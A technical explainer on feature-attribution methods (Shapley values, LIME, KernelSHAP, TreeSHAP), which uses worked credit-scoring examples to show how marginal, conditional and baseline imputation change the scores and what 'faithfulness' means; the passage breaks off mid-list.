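# Faithfulness of Shapley, LIME and feature-subset explanations, and the effect of marginal and conditional imputation

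## What do these explanations report, and when are they faithful?

A trained machine-learning model is a function f that takes d input features, such as an applicant's salary and debts, and returns a number, such as a credit rating. A reader can see how each feature affects the result when f is a short formula, but not when it is a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain such models one prediction at a time, mostly by running them on altered inputs and recording the outputs.

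The explanations take two forms. An attribution gives each feature a score, such as +50 for salary and +30 for debts, and the scores divide the prediction's difference from a reference value among the features. A feature subset is a short list of features, without scores, that supposedly account for the output. SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used methods, produce scores. People often turn these into a subset by keeping the highest few. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to do so, because they must send applicants they refuse a notice of the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposed procedure for writing these notices, which ranks candidate lists of reasons by their average Shapley score.

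Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the behaviour of the model it explains, regardless of how good the model is. If a model relies on an absurd feature, a faithful explanation lists that feature.

### Running a model on part of an input

In a toy example, a lender's model has two yes-or-no features, high salary and low debts. It gives 20 points to an applicant with neither, 50 to one with only a high salary, 30 to one with only low debts, and 100 to one with both. The lender approves anyone with 70 or more. Ana has both, so she gets 100. How much of her score comes from her salary?

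To see what the model returns for Ana's salary alone, we have to fill in something for her debts, because f has no entry for "high salary, debts unknown". Whatever we fill in is an assumption about her debts. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*, most models need all their features to make a prediction, so anyone who wants to study the effect of a few must first construct a second function that accepts subsets.

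That second function is the value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the subset S are known and an imputation rule supplies values for the withheld ones. Imputation usually means filling gaps in a dataset, but here the data are complete and the values are withheld to compute the explanation. When S contains every feature, v(S) equals f(x) under any rule. Three rules matter most. In their formulas, x_S is the known values of the input being explained, and "rest" marks the positions of the withheld features.

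- Baseline imputation: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where b is one fixed input, such as all zeros or the average of the data.
- Marginal imputation: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the withheld values come from their distribution in the data regardless of what x_S is.
- Conditional imputation: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the withheld values come only from cases that share the known ones.

Suppose that half of applicants have a high salary and half have low debts. The two tend to go together: 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a high salary, and 10% have only low debts. If the baseline is an applicant with neither, Ana's value functions are as follows.

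| Known features | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 56 | 56 |
| Salary | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Debts | 30 | 65 | 86 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rules give different results in the salary row. The baseline rule gives Ana high debts, so she gets 50. The marginal rule gives her low debts half the time, because half of all applicants have low debts, so she gets the average of 100 and 50, which is 75. The conditional rule takes her salary into account. Because 80% of high earners have low debts, she gets 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

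Each rule has a known weakness. A baseline is hard to choose. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model with gender among its features. Under an all-zeros baseline, being male gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0 and a score of −10 if they code men as 1, although both versions of the model make the same prediction for the same man. An average baseline avoids this problem but represents a person who is half male and half female. Marginal imputation needs no single reference, but it combines known and withheld values without checking that they occur together, so it can give the model off-distribution inputs, which are combinations that the data almost never contain. Conditional imputation avoids those inputs, but it requires estimating a conditional distribution for every subset, which is hard, and it spreads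 scores over correlated features whether or not the model uses them.

When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules are the same. Otherwise a user needs to know which one was used, and can't tell from the name SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values by conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, the paper approximates it by assuming independent features, which amounts to marginal imputation. Covert and colleagues note that the SHAP software also uses marginal imputation by default.

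### The Shapley value

The number of subsets grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, which is too many values of v(S) for a person to read. The Shapley value condenses them into one score per feature. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in the early 1950s as a way to split a team's earnings when what each member adds depends on who is already there.

Let the features join one at a time, credit each with the change in v at the moment it joins, and average over all possible orders. In the baseline column, salary joining first moves the total from 20 to 50, a gain of 30. Joining second, it moves the total from 30 to 100, a gain of 70. Its Shapley value is the average, 50. Debts add 10 or 50 and average 30. In general the score of feature i is

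φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features ahead of i, (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind it, and d! orders altogether. With three features the weights come to 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

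Four properties explain the formula's appeal.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.

Shapley proved that no other scoring method has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the reason, which the toy lender can illustrate. Ana's 80 points above the baseline break into three pieces: 30 for a high salary, 10 for low debts, and 40 that appear only when both are present. The null-player property and efficiency assign the first piece to salary and the second to debts. Symmetry splits the third evenly, 20 each. Additivity then lets us add the pieces,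 giving 30 + 20 = 50 for salary and 10 + 20 = 30 for debts. Any value function can be broken up this way, into pieces that each belong to one group of features, so the four properties determine every score.

The theorem applies to a given v, though, and v depends on the imputation rule. Ana's scores for salary and debts are 27 and 17 under marginal imputation, and 24 and 20 under conditional imputation. Both pairs add up to 44, the distance from 56 to 100, and both have all four properties. Chen and colleagues also interpret the marginal scores as the average of the baseline scores when the baseline is a random applicant. Applicants with neither feature (40%) yield scores of 50 and 30, those with only low debts (10%) yield 70 and 0, those with only a high salary (10%) yield 0 and 50, and those with both, like Ana, yield 0 and 0. The weighted averages are 27 and 17.

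Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v for every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Most software therefore samples subsets, although exact values can be computed faster for decision trees.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many perturbed copies of one input and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Those coefficients are the scores, and they need not add up to the prediction.

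### Three choices

Covert and colleagues showed that SHAP and LIME both belong to a class of 26 published methods that they call removal-based explanations. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which output to study, and how to summarise the results.

Removal includes the three imputation rules and some less common methods, such as blurring part of an image or training a separate model for each subset. The output can be the prediction, its error against the true answer, or that error averaged over a dataset. The choice of output changes the meaning of a score a lot. For example, a feature that pushes a prediction strongly in the wrong direction has a large effect on the prediction but reduces accuracy.

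The choice of summary also matters, even with everything else fixed. In the baseline column, removing one feature at a time from the full set gives salary 70 points and debts 50. These add up to more than the 80 points to be explained, because both include the 40 points the features share. Adding each feature alone to the empty set gives 30 and 10, which leaves out the shared points. Each feature's Shapley value is halfway between its two figures. A subset summary might instead give the fewest features that keep v(S) at or above the approval line of 70. For the same model and applicant, that answer depends on how the withheld feature is filled in. Baseline imputation takes both features to reach the line. Under marginal imputation, salary alone is enough, with 75 points, but debts alone reach only 65. Under conditional imputation, either feature is enough.

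The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. When two explanations of the same prediction conflict, it is useful to check which of the choices differ, and often only one does.

### Four standards of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" covers several requirements, so it doesn't pick out one right combination. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions for *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Four standards recur, and an explanation can meet one while failing another.

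**An unused feature gets no credit.** If changing a feature never changes f, its score should be zero and no subset should include it. Baseline and marginal imputation guarantee this for Shapley values. When f ignores a feature, adding it to S never changes v(S), so its Shapley value is zero by the null-player property. Conditional imputation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a simpler lender's model awards 100 points for a high salary and 0 otherwise, and ignores home ownership, which is also recorded. Half the applicants have high salaries, and exactly those applicants own their homes. Before any features are known, the expected output is 50. Knowing that an applicant has a high salary raises it to 100, and so does knowing that they own their home, because every homeowner has a high salary. For a high earner, salary and home ownership therefore each get a Shapley value of 25.

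**The scores predict how the output responds to changes.** Ribeiro and colleagues required something similar, that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input. One common measure, infidelity, uses the scores to predict the effect of each of a set of changes to the input, then averages the squared errors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the kind of altered input those interventions produce. The second condition rules out tests that depend on how the model behaves on kinds of input its training didn't cover.

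Shapley values can predict changes in the model's output poorly. Ana's baseline scores are 50 for salary and 30 for debts, but removing her high salary lowers the output by 70, and removing her low debts lowers it by 50. The scores are exact only when both are removed, which lowers the output by 80. If the three changes are equally likely, the infidelity is about 267. Scores of 56.7 for salary and 36.7 for debts reduce it to about 178, the lowest any pair of scores can reach, but they add up to about 93 instead of 80. Because 40 of the 80 points come from salary and debts jointly, no pair of scores for this model can both satisfy efficiency and minimize infidelity.

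**The reported subset preserves the prediction.** This is the natural standard for subsets, but it has no definite meaning until the imputation rule is stated, as Ana's three answers showed. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses a version called sufficiency, which is the probability that another input with the stated property gets the same decision, when inputs follow the distribution that arises in practice. At the first lender, the sufficiency of "high salary" is 0.8, because one high earner in five has high debts and is refused. The figure would change in a town with different applicants, even if the model stayed the same.

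Dasgupta and colleagues call an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. They measure this as the probability that a random input with the same explanation as x also has the same prediction. They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. LIME has no such guarantee, because inputs that share a simplified representation can get the same linear model but different predictions. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" to mean that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score must not fall.

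A method can be perfectly consistent without crediting the right features, because consistency only tests whether an explanation determines the prediction. For example, a method that always put the whole difference on home ownership and zero on everything else would be perfectly consistent, since the output could still be recovered from the scores. An explanation can also fail this test while meeting the other standards. If the second lender's explanation is just the word "salary", it leaves out the unused feature and includes the one that determines the decision, but approved and refused applicants all get the same explanation. Adding the value, as in "high salary" or "low salary", makes the explanation consistent.

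Shanklin and colleagues prove a related result for three published measures of faithfulness: infidelity and two scores for feature subsets, one computed by keeping only the reported features and the other by deleting them. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone choosing a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

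The loan notice shows why this distinction matters in practice. Suppose the second lender refuses Ben, who has a low salary and rents, and gives "does not own a home" as the reason. In that town the reason preserves the prediction, because everyone who doesn't own a home is refused, and every applicant given the same reason gets the same decision. But if Ben buys a house and reapplies on the same salary, the model will still refuse him.

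## How does filling in withheld features change Shapley values?

Ana's lender uses both of her features, but the effect of the imputation rule is easier to see with a model that ignores one. Let the input have two features, x1 and x2, and let the model be f = x1. The features are jointly normal with correlation r, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If we know the value of one feature in such a pair, the expected value of the other is r times that value. For example, if r = 0.9 and x2 = 1, the expected value of x1 is 0.9. The value functions for an input (x1, x2) are then as follows.

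| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | r·x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The columns differ only when we know x2 and withhold x1. Marginal imputation draws x1 without using x2, so the average output is 0. Conditional imputation draws x1 from inputs with the same x2, so the average output is r·x2.

Under marginal imputation, x1 adds its full value whether it joins first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (x1, 0). Under conditional imputation, x1 adds its full value if it joins first, but only x1 − r·x2 if it joins second, because x2 has already moved the expected output by r·x2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (x1 − r·x2/2, r·x2/2). At x = (1, 1) with r = 0.9, the values are (1, 0) under marginal imputation and (0.55, 0.45) under conditional imputation. Both pairs add up to 1, but conditional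 imputation gives almost half of the total to x2, which the model doesn't use.

Conditional scores reflect how knowing each value changes the expected output, which can differ from how the model uses that value. At (0, 1) the output is 0, which is also the average output, and marginal imputation gives both features a score of zero. Conditional imputation gives x1 a score of −0.45 and x2 a score of +0.45. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, and then learning that x1 = 0 lowers it back to 0.

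Conditional scores also depend on which features we list. If we list only x1, it gets a score of 1 at the input (1, 1). Listing x2 as well cuts that to 0.55, although the model hasn't changed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional imputation gave it credit and reduced the importance of the others, while marginal imputation gave it a score of zero.

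### When the model uses both features

Now let f = b1·x1 + b2·x2. Marginal imputation gives each feature its own term, b1·x1 and b2·x2. (If the features have other means, the score is b_i(x_i − mean_i).) Under conditional imputation, a known feature also tells us something about the withheld one:

- v({1}) = b1·x1 + r·b2·x1
- v({2}) = b2·x2 + r·b1·x2

With neither feature v is 0, and with both it is b1·x1 + b2·x2. Averaging what x1 adds in the two orders gives

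φ_1 = b1·x1 + r(b2·x1 − b1·x2)/2.

The second feature gets b2·x2 minus the same correction, so correlation shifts credit between the features without changing the total. Setting b1 = 1 and b2 = 0 gives the first example.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a linear model with three features, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, and explained the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, marginal and conditional imputation both give (1, 2, 3). If only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation r, the formula for conditional imputation gives them 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. At r = 0.9 these scores are nearly equal, at 2.45 and 2.55, although the model's coefficient for x3 is 50% larger than its coefficient for x2. In the simulations, the estimates also needed more samples to converge when the correlation was stronger.

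The same method extends to any number of jointly normal features. For a linear model, v(S) is the output when we replace the withheld features by their expected values,

E[X_rest | X_S = x_S] = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. For two standard normal features this reduces to r times the known value.

### Why independence removes the difference

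When features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so conditional imputation draws withheld values from the same distribution as marginal imputation. For any model, every v(S) is therefore the same under both rules, and so is every Shapley value.

If features are jointly normal, zero correlation is enough to make marginal and conditional imputation give the same Shapley values, but this isn't true in general. Suppose x1 is standard normal and x2 is always its square. They are uncorrelated, although x1 determines x2. For f = x2 at the input (2, 4), the output is 3 above its average of 1. Marginal imputation gives all 3 to x2. Conditional imputation gives each feature 1.5, because either one alone determines the output.

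Sarpong and Commey state that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. This is a good general rule, but the scores can still match for an individual prediction. In the linear formula above, the correction is zero whenever b2·x1 = b1·x2, regardless of the correlation.

### What KernelSHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional imputation but estimated them by marginal imputation, so the estimates can differ from the defined values. For f = x1 at (1, 1), where the two features have correlation r = 0.9, their definition gives (0.55, 0.45) but their estimation method gives (1, 0).

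That method is KernelSHAP, which works with any model and finds all the scores at once by regression. It chooses φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_d to minimise

Σ k(S) [ φ_0 + Σ_{i in S} φ_i − v(S) ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets S and the weights are

k(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ].

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to fit both exactly, so φ_0 must equal v(no features) and the scores must add up to f(x) − φ_0. Among the other subsets, the weights are largest for those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a subset of one feature has weight 0.1 and a subset of five has weight 0.0014, about 70 times less. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

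We can check this on the conditional column at (1, 1). With two features, each single-feature subset has weight 1/2. The exact fits require φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 1, so we minimise

½(φ_1 − 1)² + ½(φ_2 − 0.9)².

Substituting φ_2 = 1 − φ_1 gives a minimum at φ_1 = 0.55, as before. Replacing 0.9 with the marginal value, 0, moves the minimum to φ_1 = 1. The regression works for either imputation rule, and the rule affects the result only through v(S).

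In the SHAP software, those values come from a background dataset that the user supplies. For each subset, KernelSHAP copies the known values of x into the background rows, runs the model on the combined rows and averages the outputs. Many of the combined rows can be off-distribution. If x2 = 1 and r = 0.9, about half of the values KernelSHAP fills in for x1 are negative, but only about 2% of real inputs with x2 = 1 have a negative x1. Critics of marginal imputation object to such inputs, while its defenders object more to crediting a feature the model doesn't use.

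With many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of subsets. A larger sample reduces the random error, but for f = x1 the estimates still converge to (1, 0). Since version 0.47, the software by default selects the top ten features for the regression, so in a model with more than ten, a feature with a score of zero may still be used.

Estimating conditional values takes more work because there may be too few data rows that match the known features to average the model's outputs over them. In their 2022 survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which very few people in a dataset will share exactly. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe two alternatives in *shapr*, a paper on software for conditional Shapley values. One is to estimate the conditional distribution and draw the withheld values from it. The other is to fit a second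 model that predicts f(x) from the known features alone. For f = x1, regressing the outputs on x2 gives the r·x2 in the first table. Errors in the estimated distribution or the second model carry over into the scores. Jullum and colleagues report that almost all the other packages they reviewed compute only marginal Shapley values.

### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees and ensembles of them. It has two modes, which treat withheld features differently.

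The interventional mode uses marginal imputation, combining the input with rows from a background dataset, and calculates the exact Shapley values for that dataset. The path-dependent mode needs no background data because it uses counts stored in the trained trees. The algorithm follows the input's branch when a tree splits on a known feature, but if the feature is withheld, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it.

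The path-dependent mode is meant to approximate conditional imputation, but the two can differ a lot. If a tree splits only on x1, the path-dependent mode gives x2 a score of zero because x2 never affects the path, however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. True conditional imputation would give x2 credit for that correlation.

The path-dependent scores can also differ between two trees that compute the same function. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed such a pair in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. Both trees output 2.03 when feature x2 is negative. When x2 is positive, they output 1 if feature x1 is negative and 2 if x1 is positive. Tree A splits on x2 first, and tree B splits on x1 first.

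Both features are negative in 33% of the data and both are positive in 39%. Only x2 is positive in 27%, and only x1 is positive in 1%. For an input with a negative x1 and a positive x2, the output is 1. The average output is 1.74, so the scores must add up to −0.74. If we use only the sign of each feature, we get the following.

| Method | v({1}) | v({2}) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
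| Marginal | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Path-dependent, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

Each path-dependent row has one value from the marginal row and one from the conditional row. In tree A, the first split is on x2. If we withhold x2, the algorithm weights the two branches by their shares of all the training rows, which is marginal imputation. If we withhold x1 instead, the algorithm first follows the branch for positive x2, then weights the branches of the x1 split by their shares of the training rows with positive x2, which is conditional imputation. In tree B, the first split is on x1, so the two cases are reversed.

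Marginal and conditional imputation both give the two features similar scores here. The path-dependent mode scores x1 much higher than x2 in tree A, and x2 much higher than x1 in tree B. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two possible first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so a learning algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. They also show that a larger training set wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

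According to the SHAP documentation, the default mode since version 0.47 has been "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different scores for the same prediction from the same function because only one of them supplied background data. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that recent TreeSHAP releases default to the marginal rule, which is true only when the user supplies background data. Another Python library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode.

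### How a fixed baseline changes the question

For larger problems, the KernelSHAP documentation suggests a single reference value as an alternative to a full background dataset. This saves computation but replaces marginal imputation with baseline imputation. For a linear model with coefficients b_i, both methods give feature i the score b_i(x_i − mean_i) if the reference is the mean. For other models, the scores can differ a lot. For example, suppose f = x1², x1 is standard normal, and the input is x1 = 1. The marginal score is 1 − 1 = 0, because the average of x1² is 1. The score against a mean baseline is 1 − 0 = 1, because the square of the average is 0.

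Even in a linear model, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the features. Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + 3 × savings, both in thousands of dollars. Cleo has an income of 40 and savings of 10, so she scores 110 and the lender refuses her.

| Baseline | Income | Savings | Baseline's score | Cleo's score for income | Cleo's score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 30 | 20 | 120 | +20 | −30 |
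| Typical approved applicant | 55 | 12 | 146 | −30 | −6 |

Cleo's score is 10 points below the average applicant's. Her low savings are the only reason, and her income helps her in this comparison. Her score is 36 points below the typical approved applicant's, mainly because of her income. Both sets of Shapley values are exact, but they explain different gaps, so a lender writing a refusal notice has to decide which gap to explain.

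Marginal imputation similarly requires someone to choose the background data. Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that predicts an older man's risk of death. If the background data contain only older men, the scores explain how his risk differs from theirs, and his age and sex account for much less of the difference than they would if the data covered the whole population.

A fixed baseline can also create off-distribution inputs, which *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns can make attributions misleading. Any feature whose value equals the baseline's gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. For f = x1 at (1, 1), a baseline with x1 = 1 gives both features zero, even though x1 alone determines the output. Similarly, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels in an image, including those that form the object the model has recognised.

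## Does marginal imputation show what the model uses?

Marginal imputation gives a score of zero to features the model does not use. Its defenders justify it by causal reasoning and axioms. Critics object that the model's outputs on off-distribution inputs can determine the scores.

### Setting an input instead of observing it

A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain. Causal inference distinguishes observing that X = x from setting X to x, which is written do(X = x). Observing X gives us information about everything connected with X, while setting X changes only what X causes.

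Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply this distinction to a model's inputs. They separate a person's true features from the values that someone enters into the program. High earners at Ana's lender tend to have low debts, but typing "high salary" into the form doesn't change the debts field. If we set the inputs in S and leave the rest alone, the rest keep their usual distribution, so the average output is

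E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is marginal imputation. It removes the dependence between known and withheld features but keeps the correlations among the withheld ones. We don't need to know whether high salaries cause low debts, because the only assumption is that the inputs determine the output.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal averages are the correct quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately were making it worse. If they are right, Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was better than their conditional definition.

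They also ran experiments on linear models, taking b_i(x_i − mean_i) as the true contribution of feature i. For a linear model, this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal scores were bound to be closer to it than conditional scores. In one experiment, they repeatedly drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion measurements and fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal scores were closer to the assumed truth. The experiment shows that conditional scores can be far from the formula on real data, but the case for treating the formula as the truth still depends on the causal argument.

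### The argument from axioms

Shapley's theorem applies to the value function v, but users care about the model f. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) therefore ask which properties hold for f itself, and conditional imputation fails several of them.

They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The training method set seven coefficients to zero, but conditional imputation still gave those features non-zero scores. Conditional imputation can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose f = 100·x1 + x2 and the data contain only (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Raising x2 always raises the output, but the conditional score of x2 is +16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1. The marginal scores are −0.67 and +0.33, which have the expected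 signs.

Some of their criticism is about how conditional averages are estimated. They used only the training rows that exactly matched the known values. If no other row shares any of an input's values, knowing one feature identifies the row, so the first feature added gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would make all ten scores identical. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a row must be. A better estimator could fix this problem, but it would not stop unused features from getting credit.

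Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline imputation, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem about f. Apart from some technical conditions, Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only scores with five properties. Three of them restate Shapley's null-player, additivity and symmetry properties for f, with additivity extended to weighted sums of models. Symmetry now applies to two features that f treats alike, if they have the same value in the input and in the baseline. The other two have no counterpart in Shapley's list:

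- Changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change its score.
- If f never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

The theorem supports a method only to the extent that these five properties are justified. If we replace the last one with a property that requires scores proportional to the input values whenever f depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, the only method that satisfies all five is integrated gradients. This method adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

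Marginal scores are averages of baseline scores, so they keep most of these properties, including zero for unused features, but they can lose symmetry. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each equal to 1 or 2, and f = x1 + x2. At (2, 2), the feature for which 2 is the rarer value gets the higher score. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues consider it reasonable, because the rarer value is further from its feature's average and so accounts for more of the difference between f(2, 2) and the average of f.

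Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could choose the baseline so that the explanation covers only what a refused applicant can change. If the baseline has the applicant's age, for example, age gets an attribution of zero. They acknowledge that a baseline can also produce unrealistic inputs.

### A test on loan applications

Chen and colleagues (2020) compared Shapley values computed with marginal and conditional imputation on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, using features such as age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. They then ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value. Following each ranking in order, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default.

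The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal imputation is better when applicants want to know why this particular model refused them, and for most other uses that aim to explain the model itself.

This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Chen and colleagues themselves explain, the result follows from the formula. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so setting one feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal score. Ranking by these scores puts the largest reductions first, and no other ranking can do better at any step. The experiment also shows that the difference is large on real loan data, because the conditional ranking gives high ranks to features that barely affect the output.

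The test also changes one field while holding the others fixed. This matches someone editing a form, but an applicant who closes several bank accounts may change other entries too. Because the log odds are a weighted sum, changing one feature has the same effect on them whether or not the resulting combination is realistic. A more flexible model can behave quite differently on unrealistic inputs.

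### When the scores depend on inputs that never occur

Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The data contain only (1, 1), where the model f outputs 1, and (0, 0), where it outputs 0. The model also returns values for the two combinations that never occur, so let f(1, 0) = a and f(0, 1) = b.

At (1, 1), marginal imputation gives the following.

- v(no features) = 1/2
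- v({1}) = (1 + a)/2
- v({2}) = (1 + b)/2
- v(both) = 1

Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of (1 + a − b)/4 and x2 a score of (1 − a + b)/4, so their ranking depends only on a and b.

| Model | a | b | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| f = x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another model | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

All four models agree on every input in the data. Conditional imputation gives each feature a score of 0.25 in every row, because it never uses a or b. The marginal score of x1 is therefore its conditional score multiplied by (1 + a − b), which can be any number. Sarpong and Commey state this as a general result for perfectly correlated features, and conclude that a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined.

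A defender of marginal imputation can reply that f = x1 and f = x2 are different programs. If a sensor fails or an applicant lies, the model may receive (1, 0), and the first two rows correctly show which feature will then matter. This reply is good when someone has written the formula or when such inputs can arise in use. It is less convincing for the last row if a training algorithm produced the 3, because the algorithm had no examples of (1, 0) and the model's output there is a by-product of how the algorithm extrapolates.

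### How trained models fill the gaps

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies this behaviour in permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling breaks the column's relationship with the others, so the model receives the same kind of mixed inputs as under marginal imputation. For example, if the features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can produce rows that describe pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them.

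Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the others had weights between 0 and 1.5. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking of the features. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks gave rankings that placed those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the correct ranking.

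A simpler simulation showed why. The outcome depended only on x1, apart from noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Among the training data, the forest's output followed x1. But there were almost no data where one feature was high and the other low. A tree's prediction there is an average of training cases from the edge of the data, which may resemble the input in x1 or in x2, depending on the tree. The forest's output in these empty regions therefore changed with x2, and shuffling x2 made it look important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that outputs in the empty regions varied widely from one trained network to the next.

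The forest responds to x2 in those regions, so a non-zero score for x2 is faithful to f as a function on all possible inputs. But the score does not show that x2 matters for cases like those in the data. In a real example, Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and reused the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it measures how well the other features can replace temperature, not how the original forest uses it.

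These experiments measured permutation importance, so they don't show that SHAP scores are distorted to the same degree. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP has the same problem because it evaluates the model on the same kinds of mixed inputs. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously measured systematically how severe the problem is for SHAP.

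Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, worked out the SHAP scores exactly for a small model. Its first feature, x1, is standard normal, and its second, x2, is 1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative x1 with x2 = 1 is therefore impossible, and so is a positive x1 with x2 = 0. In the simplest version, the output is 0 when x1 is negative and equals x1 when it is positive. At least three models fit this perfectly:

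- the formula f = x1·x2, which continues in a straight line into the impossible regions
- a decision tree that splits first on x2 and then on x1, which returns a constant there
- a decision tree that uses only x1.

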